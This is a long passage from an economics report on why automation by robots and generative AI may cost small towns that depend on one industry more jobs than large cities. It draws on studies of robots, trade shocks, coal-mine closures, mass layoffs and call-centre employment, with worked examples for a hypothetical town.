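The local figures matter more to a town, because most of the benefits go elsewhere. In the calculation above, the car town has 4.18 more robots per thousand workers than the large city. If each of these lowers the employment ratio by 0.39 points, the town's ratio would fall by 1.6 points more than the city's. In a town with 50,000 people of working age, that would mean about 800 fewer people in work.

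Manufacturing accounted for 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall in the employment ratio, and most of the rest came from businesses such as builders, shops and personal services. In Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, Acemoglu explains that displaced factory workers compete with lower-paid workers for other jobs, while demand falls for some shops and services. The employment ratio fell by 0.57 points for men and 0.34 for women, and women's losses were mostly outside manufacturing.

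About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs left the labour force rather than being counted as unemployed, so a town's unemployment rate would have understated the damage. Over the longer period from 1990 to 2014, the effect was smaller on the employment ratio (0.25 points) but larger on wages (1.13%). Some people may have returned to work at lower pay.

### How much depends on the car industry

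Car-making had 38% of all industrial robots, and its share of local jobs explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots between zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a method developed by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift to calculate how much each industry contributes to their estimates. Car-making's weight was between 50% and 90%, depending on the version of the estimate. The study therefore largely compares car-making areas with the rest of the country. If those areas suffered for another reason, such as competition from foreign carmakers, their estimates could include that damage in the effect of robots.

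Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether the car industry explains the effect by separating the robots in car plants from all others. Each additional car-industry robot per thousand workers lowered the employment ratio by 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for robots in other industries. The difference is well within the margin of error. Leaving out the ten most exposed commuting zones, including Detroit, raised the estimated overall decline from 0.45 to 0.57 points. The results also held when they accounted for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea. The car industry therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although the estimate for other industries is less precise.

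Shift-share studies can also look more precise than they are. When car sales fall, dozens of car towns suffer together, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel developed a way to calculate margins of error that allows for this. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it and found no systematic difference, perhaps because they had already accounted for Chinese imports and the general decline of manufacturing. Even so, their study has only 19 industries, and one of them dominates. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the exact figure of 0.39 is less certain.

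### Why Germany and China had different results

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used a similar method to study German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. They found that robots had no effect on total employment, because new service jobs made up for the lost manufacturing jobs. Most existing manufacturing workers stayed with their employer, many in a different occupation. Much of the decline in manufacturing jobs came from hiring fewer young people.

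In *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang followed households in China rather than counting the jobs in each place. They found that people in areas more exposed to robots were less likely to work and earned less per hour, and that those who kept their jobs worked longer hours. The losses fell mainly on less educated workers. Exposed workers were also more likely to take technical training or retire early.

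Acemoglu and Restrepo's model offers a partial explanation for the different results. Robots replace people in some tasks, but they also lower costs, which can increase sales and create work elsewhere. The net effect on jobs depends on how large the savings are and where the money goes. Germany exported more than six times as many robotics products per worker as the United States, so more of the gains from automation may have stayed in the country. German unions and works councils, which give employees a say in company decisions, probably also encouraged employers to retrain people instead of dismissing them. The Chinese result is harder to compare because the study follows individuals, so it can find losses among exposed workers even if other people fill new jobs nearby.

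The German figures are averages too, and a small factory town may not attract the new service jobs.

### Do small places lose more per robot?

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their main estimates that one more robot per thousand workers has the same effect in every zone. A concentrated car town therefore loses more in these estimates because it gets more robots, and they don't show whether each robot does more harm there. A direct test would compare places with the same exposure but different sizes or levels of concentration.

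The study does contain some indirect evidence. Its main results weight each zone by population, so Detroit counts far more than Alpena. Acemoglu and Restrepo also reported results that weight every zone equally, which gives the many small zones most of the influence. The table shows the fall in the employment ratio, in percentage points, for each additional robot per thousand workers.

| Comparison | Weighted by population | All zones equal |
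|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 as one period | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 1990–2000 and 2000–2007 as two periods | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Two periods, allowing for each zone's own trend | 0.51 | 1.01 |

The estimate is higher in every row when small zones count equally, and twice as high in the last row. This is consistent with greater harm in small places but does not prove it. The difference in the first row is too small to be meaningful. When all zones count equally, the estimate for 1970 to 1990 is also −0.22 points. That could be chance, but it makes an earlier decline in small zones harder to rule out.

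There is less evidence that each robot does more harm in places with more concentrated economies. If it did, leaving out the most exposed zones should lower the average effect, but doing so raised it slightly. This evidence is also weak, because exposure depends on which industries an area has as well as how concentrated its economy is.

### AI's local effects before ChatGPT

Economists have applied the same approach to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) studied US commuting zones from 2000 to 2020, measuring AI adoption by job growth in AI-related professions. AI lowered the employment rate in the average zone by 0.6 percentage points compared with no adoption, according to *AI adoption and jobs*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the study. The published version (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2025) attributes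 more of the effect to services than to manufacturing. Low-skill and production workers lost most, while employment rose among the best-paid workers and in scientific and technical occupations.

Huang (2024), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, also found that the employment ratio fell more between 2010 and 2021 in zones with higher AI adoption. Most of the losses were in manufacturing and low-skill services.

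Like the estimates for robots, these compare places with one another. A later version by Huang (2025) uses a model to estimate the national effect. If one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the national employment ratio could change by −0.20 to +0.15 points, depending on how much money AI saves. AI could therefore reduce employment in one town relative to another while raising it nationally.

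Nearly all of this adoption came before generative AI, so the results may not apply to it. The results show losses among production workers, whereas exposure scores for language models are highest for office and technical work.

### What generative AI has done so far

Most research on the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 compares occupations across a whole country, not towns. The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in records from the payroll company ADP that employment fell more among young people in highly exposed occupations, while older workers showed little difference. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives the relative fall for workers aged 22 to 25 as 16%.

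*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar result. From early 2025, employment of people under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation (a measure of how far occupations typically differ from the average) of additional exposure. Part-time employment fell by about 7%, but full-time employment did not clearly change. Employers may be cutting hours and hiring before they dismiss permanent staff, which would fit the gradual adjustment seen in German factories.

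Other studies dispute that AI is the cause. A 2026 Brookings review describes two that found that job advertisements for exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet, who wrote one of them, think rising interest rates fit the timing better. The review finds the evidence inconclusive.

Finding no clear effect also doesn't show that there is none. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) examines employment growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. More exposed occupations grew slightly more slowly, but the margin of error includes zero. For 2016 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the same calculation shows more exposed occupations growing faster by a similar amount. With this much noise in the data, a moderate loss of jobs could go unnoticed.

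Waldron, in *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?*, reports that 19% of Indiana businesses used AI in early February 2026. Job advertisements had fallen since 2022 by 41% in exposed occupations and 35% in others, but some of the decline was a return to normal after a surge in hiring. Advertised pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by 16% in exposed occupations and 11% in others. That could mean that AI makes some workers more valuable, or that employers have stopped advertising the lower-paid jobs. Because the figures cover the whole state, they also can't show whether smaller cities such as Columbus and Kokomo are doing worse than Indianapolis.

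The Brookings review suggests that the damage may be less concentrated than it was after factory closures, because clerical jobs exist almost everywhere and people who lose one may have other employers nearby. They are less likely to have that option in a college town with one main employer.

So far there has been no wave of AI layoffs. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect low hiring and few dismissals to continue through 2027, with AI displacing more people in later years. The latest layoff announcements fit this view. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 121,401 announced job cuts to AI between January and October 2026. The total rose by only 5,226 in September and October combined, compared with an average of about 14,500 a month from January through August.

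The Goldman Sachs economists also warn that the full effect may not appear until a recession. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations fell sharply and did not recover. A town might therefore see little change for several years and then lose many jobs at once, when other employers are also cutting staff.

### Conflicting figures on call centres

Call centres are common employers in smaller cities, and AI can already handle many customer enquiries. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, cites an estimate that 86% of customer service representatives' tasks have high potential for automation. If AI were eliminating office jobs on a large scale, call centres should be among the first to lose them.

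The employment figures seem to conflict. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after not falling in any earlier quarter since 2009. But Rogelberg reports that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies serve more customers and need more staff.

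Both sets of figures could be right. Revelio Labs says the decline began in high-income countries, and the Philippines could gain work from them while the global total shrinks. The Philippine figures come from an association of technology and outsourcing companies, so they may include other kinds of office work. They also end in 2025, while Revelio Labs found the steepest fall in the most recent quarter. Slok points to falling unemployment in the Philippines and India, but a national unemployment rate is a poor test because growth in other industries can hide losses in this one.

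Employment can fall for reasons other than AI. Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years and now employs about 40,000 people. The head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). An industry that depends on foreign clients has reason to play down the threat from AI, but the hurricane and the labour shortage could account for much of the loss.

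Smaller cities in rich countries could lose call-centre jobs both to software and to cheaper workers abroad. Call-centre growth in the Philippines therefore doesn't show that jobs in these cities are safe, and some of it may have come from work that moved out of them. Revelio Labs also tracked people who left call centres in middle-income countries. Of those who moved to other work, only 10.8% got better-paid jobs in technical support, customer success (helping clients get more from a product), or software and data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

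## Why the same job loss costs more in a small, concentrated town

In the earlier example, the same rate of automation eliminated 7.5% of the jobs in a town and 0.9% in a large city, because the industry made up a larger part of the town's economy. Each lost job may also do more harm in the town. Its other industries may be too small to offset the loss, its suppliers and shops depend on the same wages, and its displaced workers have few other employers to turn to. New kinds of work also tend to start in larger cities. Some of these problems come from depending on one industry and others from being small, and the research doesn't always separate the two.

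### Fewer industries to offset a loss

The growth of a town's employment is the average growth of its industries, weighted by their shares of local jobs. Suppose that growth has the same variance, $\sigma^2$, in every industry, and that one industry's good and bad years are independent of another's. The variance of the town's employment growth is then

$$\text{Var}(g) = \sum_i s_i^2\,\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 H$$

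Here $s_i$ is industry $i$'s share of local jobs and $H$ is the Herfindahl index. The shares are squared because multiplying a quantity by $s$ multiplies its variance by $s^2$.

If the example town has one industry with 25% of jobs and 25 industries with 3% each, its index is 0.085. A city with 33 industries of equal size has an index of 0.030. If employment growth in each industry has a standard deviation of 10% a year, total employment growth has a standard deviation of 2.9% in the town and 1.7% in the city.

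Real industries often rise and fall together. If every pair of industries has the same correlation, $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$\text{Var}(g) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + (1-\rho)H\right]$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 6.0% in the town and 5.7% in the city. Both places are much less stable than before, and the town is only slightly less stable than the city, because diversification doesn't help against a shock that hits every industry at once. A recession is one such shock, and software that automates clerical work in every industry could be another. A diverse economy should therefore protect a city better against specialised machines than against generative AI.

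Some pairs of industries are also more correlated than others, and a town's suppliers tend to grow and shrink with its main industry. Suppose five of the town's smaller industries, which together have 15% of its jobs, always move with the largest one, and the rest are independent. The town then behaves as if 40% of its jobs were in a single industry, and the standard deviation rises from 2.9% to 4.2%. A Herfindahl index based on official industry codes would still be 0.085, because the codes list the six industries separately.

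*Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2017) studied 62 mass layoffs of at least 500 jobs each in West Germany between 1981 and 2004. In the years of the layoffs, employment fell by about 1.7% in West German districts on average and by 7.4% in the affected industries. The plants that made the layoffs cut 39% of their jobs. Their industries were clearly in trouble, but most of the shock was specific to those plants rather than shared with other firms in the industry.

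The number of employers therefore matters as well as the number of industries. The formula also works for firms, using each firm's share of local jobs instead of each industry's. If all 10,000 of the town's main-industry jobs are at one plant, that plant adds 0.0625 to the index. Ten independent firms with 1,000 jobs each would add only 0.006 in total. *Granular Origins of Agglomeration* (Kikuchi and O'Connor, 2026) estimates that in Japanese manufacturing, the ups and downs of a few large firms explain 10% to 20% of the measured benefits of a larger labour market in the smallest commuting zones, but only 2% to 4% in Tokyo.

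The formula uses variance, which counts good years as well as bad ones, so it shows that a concentrated town faces more risk but not that it loses more jobs on average. The extra risk is harmful overall only if one large loss does more damage than several small ones of the same total size. That depends on what happens afterward to the town's other firms and to the people looking for work.

### Jobs lost at suppliers and shops

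When a factory cuts jobs, its suppliers may lose orders, and its former workers spend less with local shops and builders. The local multiplier is the number of other local jobs gained or lost for each job gained or lost in an industry that sells outside the town. Some economists also count the original job, so their multiplier of 1.5 is the same as 0.5 here.

In a widely cited 2010 estimate, the economist Enrico Moretti found that each new job in American metropolitan industries that sell elsewhere came with about 1.6 jobs in businesses that serve local customers. Jasper van Dijk of the University of Oxford re-examined that result in *Local multipliers in United States cities*, found some discrepancies, and estimated 0.84 using a method van Dijk considered more reliable. However, van Dijk's later article, *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (2017), reported 1.6 to 1.7, close to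 Moretti's original figure. It estimated 2.0 to 2.3 for jobs held by high-wage workers and found no significant effect for low-wage workers.

Coal mining provides some of the best evidence of what happens to a town when jobs disappear. *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2004) compared 32 coal-dependent counties in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia with 139 counties that had no coal. Each mining job created in the boom of the 1970s added 0.17 jobs in construction, shops and services, while each mining job lost in the bust of the 1980s eliminated 0.35. The boom and bust had little effect on manufacturing, which sells mostly to customers elsewhere.

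The German layoffs directly removed 1.9% of a district's jobs on average, or about 1,700. Four years later, employment in those districts was 3.7% lower than in similar districts without a mass layoff. Some of that gap came from further cuts at the same plants. Gathmann and colleagues calculated that businesses serving local customers lost 0.4 jobs for each job cut in the original layoff.

But the other firms that sold outside the district shrank by 3.5%, compared with 1.4% for local services. Firms in the same broad industry as the layoff plant shrank most, by 5%. Gathmann and colleagues attribute most of this to the loss of advantages that neighbouring firms had shared, such as a supply of skilled workers and the exchange of ideas. Lost orders don't seem to be the main reason, because industries with closer trading links to the plant's industry didn't shrink more. In a carpet town, then,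 a large layoff at one mill could weaken the other mills, and a multiplier that counts only shops and services would leave out those losses.

Vom Berge and Schmillen (2023), also using German data, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*. They found that local spillovers softened the net loss of jobs. Earlier work by the same two economists had found no harmful spillovers, and Gathmann and colleagues attributed the difference from their own results to the smaller layoffs it covered. That explanation is plausible, since neighbouring firms can absorb fifty skilled workers more easily than two thousand. If it is right, large layoffs do disproportionate damage, and counting lost jobs understates the risk to concentrated towns. However, a comparison of separate studies is only weak evidence for this.

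A more recent coal bust looks worse than the 1980s bust. Between 2011 and 2016, the number of active Appalachian coal mines fell from 673 to 307. *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures* (Nason, Scavette and Stephens, 2026) compares 81 counties that lost mines with 39 coal counties that did not. The median county with closures lost only 97 mining jobs, and the mean loss was 249. Yet by 2021, total employment in these counties was about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been, and output was 17% lower. Employment fell by 13% in transport and warehousing and by 6% in shops. The multiplier was 0.6 after five years and 1.0 after ten.

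### What the multipliers mean for the example town

The town lost 3,000 of its 40,000 jobs directly. The table adds the knock-on losses that different estimates imply.

| Estimate | Other jobs lost per job | Other jobs lost in the town | Total loss, share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, coal bust, yearly changes | 0.35 | 1,050 | 10.1% |
| Gathmann and colleagues, local services only | 0.40 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
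| Nason and colleagues, after ten years | 1.0 | 3,000 | 15.0% |
| Black and colleagues, coal bust, five-year changes | 1.10 | 3,300 | 15.8% |
| Moretti, based on job gains | 1.59 | 4,770 | 19.4% |

A total of 4,050 to 6,300 jobs is reasonable for a small town. Moretti's figure is less suitable because it is based on employment growth in metropolitan areas.

The length of the period measured explains much of the variation in the estimates. Black and colleagues got 0.35 using one-year changes and 1.10 using five-year changes. A shop may survive one year of poor sales but close in the third. The German firms near a mass layoff also did not begin to shrink until a year afterwards.

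It is also unclear whether coal jobs have become more important to their towns, because the estimates being compared cover periods of different lengths. Nason and colleagues conclude that each lost coal job led to the loss of roughly three times as many other jobs as in the 1980s, 1.0 compared with 0.35. They suggest this may be because businesses saw the recent decline as permanent and because coal workers' pay advantage over other local workers had grown from 53% in 1986 to 102% in 2011. But their figure covers ten years, while the older one covers yearly changes. Over five years, the number of other jobs lost per coal job was 1.10 in the 1980s and 0.6 in the 2010s, so it may not have risen at all. The recent figure could be too low, however, because Nason and colleagues divided the total loss by all the coal jobs that the affected counties had in 2011, including those that survived.

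Pay matters even if it doesn't explain that comparison. A worker who earns twice the local average spends more in the town, which fits van Dijk's finding that only high-wage jobs have a clear multiplier. A town could therefore lose more service jobs when automation replaces a few well-paid technicians than when it replaces the same number of packers.

Estimates of the job multiplier also depend on the size of the area studied. *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (Bartik and Sotherland, 2019) estimates that each new job adds a total of 0.9 to 1.2 jobs in a county, 1.3 to 1.8 in a local labour market and 1.9 to 2.0 in a state, counting the original job. The total is higher in a wider area because more of the suppliers and the shops workers use are inside it. It can fall below 1 in a county because a new employer pushes up land prices and wages, which drives some other businesses away.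 After a job loss, the reverse should happen, as cheaper premises and available workers attract some employers.

The estimates also vary between countries and industries. *Manufacturing Growth and Local Multipliers in China* (Wang and Chanda, 2016) estimates that ten additional manufacturing jobs in Chinese cities created 3.4 jobs in local services.

Bartik and Sotherland found that the multiplier neither rises nor falls with the size of the local labour market. With the same multiplier of 1.10, the example town loses 15.8% of its jobs and the large city 1.9%. The gap grows from 6.6 to 13.9 percentage points, but the town's percentage loss is still about eight times the city's, as it was before the knock-on losses. A low employment rate among people of prime working age did raise the multiplier somewhat, so knock-on losses are likely to be somewhat larger in towns that were already struggling,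 whatever their size.

The coal study can't show whether each lost job does more damage in a county that depends more on coal. Counties with 6.9% of their jobs in coal suffered about 50% more economic damage than the average affected county, which had 4.7%. But the calculation assumes that damage rises in proportion to coal's share of jobs, and 6.9 is about 50% more than 4.7, so the difference reflects those counties' larger share of coal jobs.

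### Few other employers to turn to

The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that a skilled worker dismissed from an isolated factory "has no easy refuge" (quoted in Neffke, Otto and Hidalgo 2018). He was contrasting such a factory with a district where many employers need the same skill. A town that depends on one industry may have a single isolated factory or many such employers. A carpet worker in Dalton who loses a job at one mill can apply to others nearby and probably has better prospects than a carpet worker in Chicago. That advantage disappears if the mills all automate within a few years of each other.

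In *Thick-market effects and churning in the labor market*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) used census data and surveys of displaced workers to show that American workers change occupation and industry less often in densely populated areas, even after losing a job involuntarily. Dense labour markets apparently make it easier for people to find another job that uses what they already know. In thinly populated areas, a machinist is more likely to have to start again in a different trade. Younger workers, however, changed occupation more often in dense areas, perhaps because they can try out several kinds of work there.

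A displaced worker needs a vacancy that calls for similar skills. *Skill Remoteness and Post-layoff Labor Market Outcomes* (Macaluso 2025) measures how much the skills used in a worker's last job differ from those required by other jobs in the same local labour market. After a layoff, workers whose old jobs were more remote by this measure had persistently lower earnings and were more likely to change occupation or move away. Macaluso's 2023 working paper put the earnings difference between workers above and below the median remoteness at more than $10,000 over four years.

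Unlike the adaptive capacity index, this measure compares workers with the jobs in their own city instead of those in the whole country. In a mill town, a laid-off accountant has more places to use the same skills than a loom fixer does, because nearly every employer needs accounts and only the mills need looms. Macaluso also found that jobs lost in recessions are more remote by this measure than those lost in booms. If firms wait for a recession to automate, their workers could face the poorest job matches when vacancies are scarcest.

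Having few employers in a town can also lower pay for those who do find work. Economists measure employer concentration with the same Herfindahl index, applied to each employer's share of vacancies in one occupation and area. In *Concentration in US labor markets* (Azar, Marinescu and colleagues, 2020), the average market had an index of 4,378 on the 10,000-point scale, equivalent to 2.3 employers of equal size. By the threshold American competition authorities used at the time, 60% of markets were highly concentrated, but they contained only 16% of employment because most were small. According to a summary by IESE Business School, employer concentration is lower in more populated areas.

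An earlier study of more than 8,000 American labour markets, Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum's *Labor Market Concentration*, found that advertised wages were 5% to 17% lower in a market at the 75th percentile of concentration than in one at the 25th. For a job that would otherwise pay $20 an hour, that is a cut of $1 to $3.40. The range is wide because the two figures come from different statistical methods, and only the higher figure comes from a method designed to remove the influence of other local conditions. Both studies treat each occupation as a separate market, which exaggerates concentration if a warehouse worker could just as easily take a job driving a forklift in a factory.

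### When a denser labour market doesn't help

In *Opportunities and competition in thick labor markets*, however, Haller and Heuermann (2020) found that dense labour markets had two opposing effects on German workers who lost their jobs when plants closed. More vacancies within reach shortened their unemployment, but more competing job seekers lengthened it. The effect of competition was larger after adjustment for differences between workers in different regions, which helps to explain why unemployment lasts longer in cities.

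Losing a job isn't always worse in a small town. One person laid off from a closing bakery may do better in a small town with plenty of openings than in a city full of other applicants. But the outcome depends heavily on how many people lose their jobs at once, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that in both the town and the city, the unemployed equal 4% of the number of jobs and vacancies equal 3%. Automation then removes 30% of the main industry's jobs at once.

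| | Town | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | 1,200 | 60,000 |
| Job seekers before the layoffs | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| Job seekers after the layoffs | 4,600 | 98,000 |
| Job seekers per vacancy, before | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Job seekers per vacancy, after | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Competition for vacancies nearly triples in the town but rises by less than a quarter in the city. The difference again comes from the town's concentration, not its size. The knock-on losses would increase competition further by reducing vacancies, while gradual automation would spread it over several years.

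Size matters more for the variety of vacancies. The town's 1,200 openings may include two or three for an industrial machinery mechanic, all at the employers that have just stopped hiring. A city's 60,000 openings are more likely to include something suitable, even if many people apply. Workers who don't wait for a suitable job usually take a pay cut, change occupation or move, and any of these can cost them more than a few extra months of unemployment.

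### Where new kinds of work start

Technology also creates jobs, but not necessarily in the places where it eliminates them. New kinds of work often need specialists and customers who are easiest to find in large cities. Frank and colleagues found that mathematicians, chemists and similar workers concentrate heavily in large cities, which suggests that small towns start at a disadvantage.

Generative AI followed this pattern at first. In the year to July 2023, ten metropolitan areas had over 60% of American job postings for generative AI work, according to Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs*. Nearly a quarter were in the San Francisco Bay Area. A few weeks earlier, Brookings had found that almost half of such postings were in six large coastal areas.

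These figures are more than three years old and cover only the beginning of the technology's spread. They also describe jobs in which people build or work directly with generative AI. If a clinic in a small town uses AI to see more patients and hires another nurse, the figures do not include that nurse's job. The places that develop a technology may not be the ones that gain most from using it.

*Could Savannah be the Next San Jose?* (2024), a paper by the economists Scott Abrahams and Frank Levy on the effects of large language models, forecasts that some mid-sized cities in the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South will gain. Business Report's *Will AI take jobs away from Baton Rouge professionals?* explains that Abrahams and Levy based the forecast on the fall in manufacturing employment in the 1980s. If AI reduces demand for office and technical workers as other forces once reduced demand for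 factory workers, the cities with the most exposed workers could lose ground to others.

*How AI could reshape the economic geography of America* (The Star, 2024) lists Chattanooga, Tennessee, among the cities likely to benefit from AI. Abrahams and Levy favour cities with educated workers, affordable housing and jobs that AI is less likely to replace or disrupt. According to MIT News, these cities could use AI to become more productive and so attract people from elsewhere. Baton Rouge and New Orleans also have relatively low exposure to AI.

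It is too early to test this forecast, and its central comparison is questionable. Factory workers in the 1980s often had skills of little use in growing industries. The programmers and analysts most exposed to AI have more savings and more transferable skills, and many of them live in the cities where new AI companies start. San Jose might lose many existing jobs and still gain most of the new ones.

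Even if Abrahams and Levy are right, their forecast is about cities like Chattanooga, which is several times the size of Dalton. A factory town with cheap houses but few graduates has only some of the advantages they list. Whether such a town benefits could then depend on how far it is from a larger city. Some Dalton residents could commute the 30 or so miles to new jobs in Chattanooga, while a more isolated town would have to attract the employers itself.

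### The case for specialising

A town that avoided depending on one industry might be poorer, because it would miss the benefits of having similar firms close together. Gathmann and colleagues estimated that a 1% fall in local employment in industries that sell outside the area lowers those industries' productivity by 0.22%. If job growth raises productivity at the same rate, a cluster that adds 10% more jobs becomes about 2% more productive.

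Successful clusters can also create many other jobs. Bartik and Sotherland found that where high-tech industries are already well established, each new high-tech job leads to almost three jobs in total, compared with fewer than two for the average job. This effect rises quickly once the cluster is slightly larger than average and then levels off, so a town doesn't need extreme concentration to get most of the benefit.

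Workers face a similar trade-off. Using French and American data, Barany and Holzheu (2025) found that specialised workers are more productive in their jobs but less likely to find a new one after losing it. Their results suggest that for people out of work, the lower chance of finding a job outweighs the gain in productivity.

The German plants with mass layoffs had paid about 27% more than the average plant in their district. For a rough calculation, suppose that the example town's main industry pays that much more than its other employers, and that an ordinary local job pays one unit a year. Before automation, the town earns 42,700 units a year, which is 2,700 more than if all its jobs were ordinary. After it loses 3,000 of the well-paid jobs and between 1,050 and 3,300 others, it earns between 35,590 and 37,840 units if nobody finds new work. That is 2,160 to 4,410 units a year less than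 the town with only ordinary jobs would earn, so the extra pay from ten years before automation would cover the shortfall for about six to twelve years.

Specialisation could be worthwhile for such a town, particularly if the good years last for decades and many of the displaced workers find other jobs. But the people who earned the extra pay from specialisation aren't always the ones who lose their jobs. A worker hired a year before the layoffs has earned little of that extra pay and may bear a large part of the loss.

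Large cities can also depend on a narrow range of work. According to Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, generative AI could change at least half of the tasks for 43% of workers in San Jose, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. Concentration would make San Jose's economy volatile, as it does a carpet town's. A wave of layoffs would hurt its restaurants and builders, and leave thousands of people with similar skills competing for the same vacancies. Unlike most small towns, though, San Jose has many employers in other fields and a record of starting new industries.

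## How towns and their workers adjusted to the loss of factories and mines

Many people stayed in the parts of the United States hit hardest by the growth of Chinese imports after 2001. Those places eventually gained jobs relative to the rest of the country, but few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Economists found this by following individual workers for almost two decades. They had long expected people to leave a place that had lost its main industry, so that unemployment there would return to normal within a few years.

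### The expectation that workers would leave

In *Regional Evolutions* (1992), Blanchard and Katz studied how American states had responded to job losses over the previous forty years. When a state lost jobs relative to the rest of the country, its unemployment rate rose and some people stopped looking for work. Both effects disappeared after about five to seven years, but the jobs did not come back. Unemployment fell because workers left the state. An initial loss of 1% of a state's employment typically grew to about 1.7% after four years and then settled at about 1.5%.

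Wages in the affected states also fell, and took about ten years to recover. Lower wages attracted some employers, but not enough to replace the lost jobs. Because house prices fell too, wages bought almost as much as before. Blanchard and Katz therefore thought people left because they couldn't find work, not because their wages bought less.

They did not measure migration directly, but inferred it from an accounting identity:

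$$\Delta e = \Delta r + \Delta p + m$$

Here $\Delta e$ is the percentage change in a state's employment, $\Delta r$ the change in the share of the labour force with a job, $\Delta p$ the change in the share of working-age people in the labour force, and $m$ the change in the working-age population, all relative to the national average. If employment falls by 1% and changes in the two shares account for 0.4 percentage points of that, the working-age population must have fallen by 0.6%.

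Dao, Furceri and Loungani, in *Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States*, repeated this calculation with data up to 2013. The results implied that for every ten workers who lost their jobs, six left the state within a year, two became unemployed and two left the labour force. But employment can also fall because people move away for other reasons, and this method can wrongly treat their departure as a result of job losses. Dao and colleagues therefore used a shift-share measure to isolate falls in employers' demand for labour, and checked the results against direct records of migration. They found no statistically significant net departure in the first year, when nearly all the job losses appeared as unemployment.

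People did leave in the long run, so the original conclusion still holds over that period. But the population response in the first five years had weakened since the early 1990s, because fewer people were leaving struggling states. These studies also cover whole states, so they don't count a family that moves from a mill town to a city in the same state.

### How jobs returned while the employment ratio stayed low

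China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the manufactured goods bought in the United States rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007 and then levelled off. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed the effects until 2019. They linked payroll records from 43 states with census and tax data to track the same people from job to job.

Autor and colleagues estimated each commuting zone's exposure to the growth of Chinese imports with a shift-share measure like the one for robots. To exclude changes in what Americans wanted to buy, they predicted American imports from China using Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. They also adjusted for each zone's overall share of factory jobs, so the estimates mainly compare places that made different goods, such as furniture or aircraft.

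The table shows the estimated effects in a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. The rows for jobs are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the last row is in percentage points.

| Change since 2000, relative to a zone with average exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
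| Employment-to-population ratio | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019, about one in seven factory jobs had been lost, and losses had continued long after imports levelled off. Other jobs made up for only some of the loss in the first decade, then grew quickly. Someone who lost a factory job at 50 in 2001 would have been about 60 when other jobs began to grow quickly.

Employment can grow while the employment ratio falls if the population grows faster than the number of jobs. Autor and colleagues separate the two effects:

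$$\frac{E_1}{P_1}-\frac{E_0}{P_0}=\frac{E_1-E_0}{P_0}+\left(\frac{E_1}{P_1}-\frac{E_1}{P_0}\right)$$

Suppose a town has 50,000 people of working age, of whom 35,000, or 70%, have jobs. In line with the estimates for 2019, it loses 700 factory jobs and gains 1,750 others, so 36,050 people have jobs. If the working-age population grows to 52,250, the share with jobs falls to 69%. The net gain in jobs raises the share by 2.1 percentage points, and the population growth lowers it by 3.1. This 4.5% population growth is close to the roughly 5% that Autor and colleagues estimate for a zone with this exposure.

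### Who got the new jobs

More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, including doctors' offices, hospitals, nursing homes and schools. Most of the others were in restaurants and shops, especially grocery stores and supercentres. These industries generally pay similar workers less than manufacturing does. In 2000, 83% of factory workers without a college degree were in industries with above-average pay premiums (the extra pay an industry offers after allowing for differences between workers), compared with 37% of workers without a degree outside manufacturing. By 2019, jobs in the bottom third of the national earnings distribution made up 62% of the net gain in exposed zones, and jobs in the top third made up 6%.

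Women gained almost three times as many jobs as men. Nearly all of the net gain went to college graduates, and most of it went to US-born Hispanic workers and to college-educated immigrants, mainly from Asia. Employment fell among US-born white and Black workers without a college degree.

The payroll records also show where these workers came from. The next table converts the estimates into jobs for the town with 50,000 working-age people.

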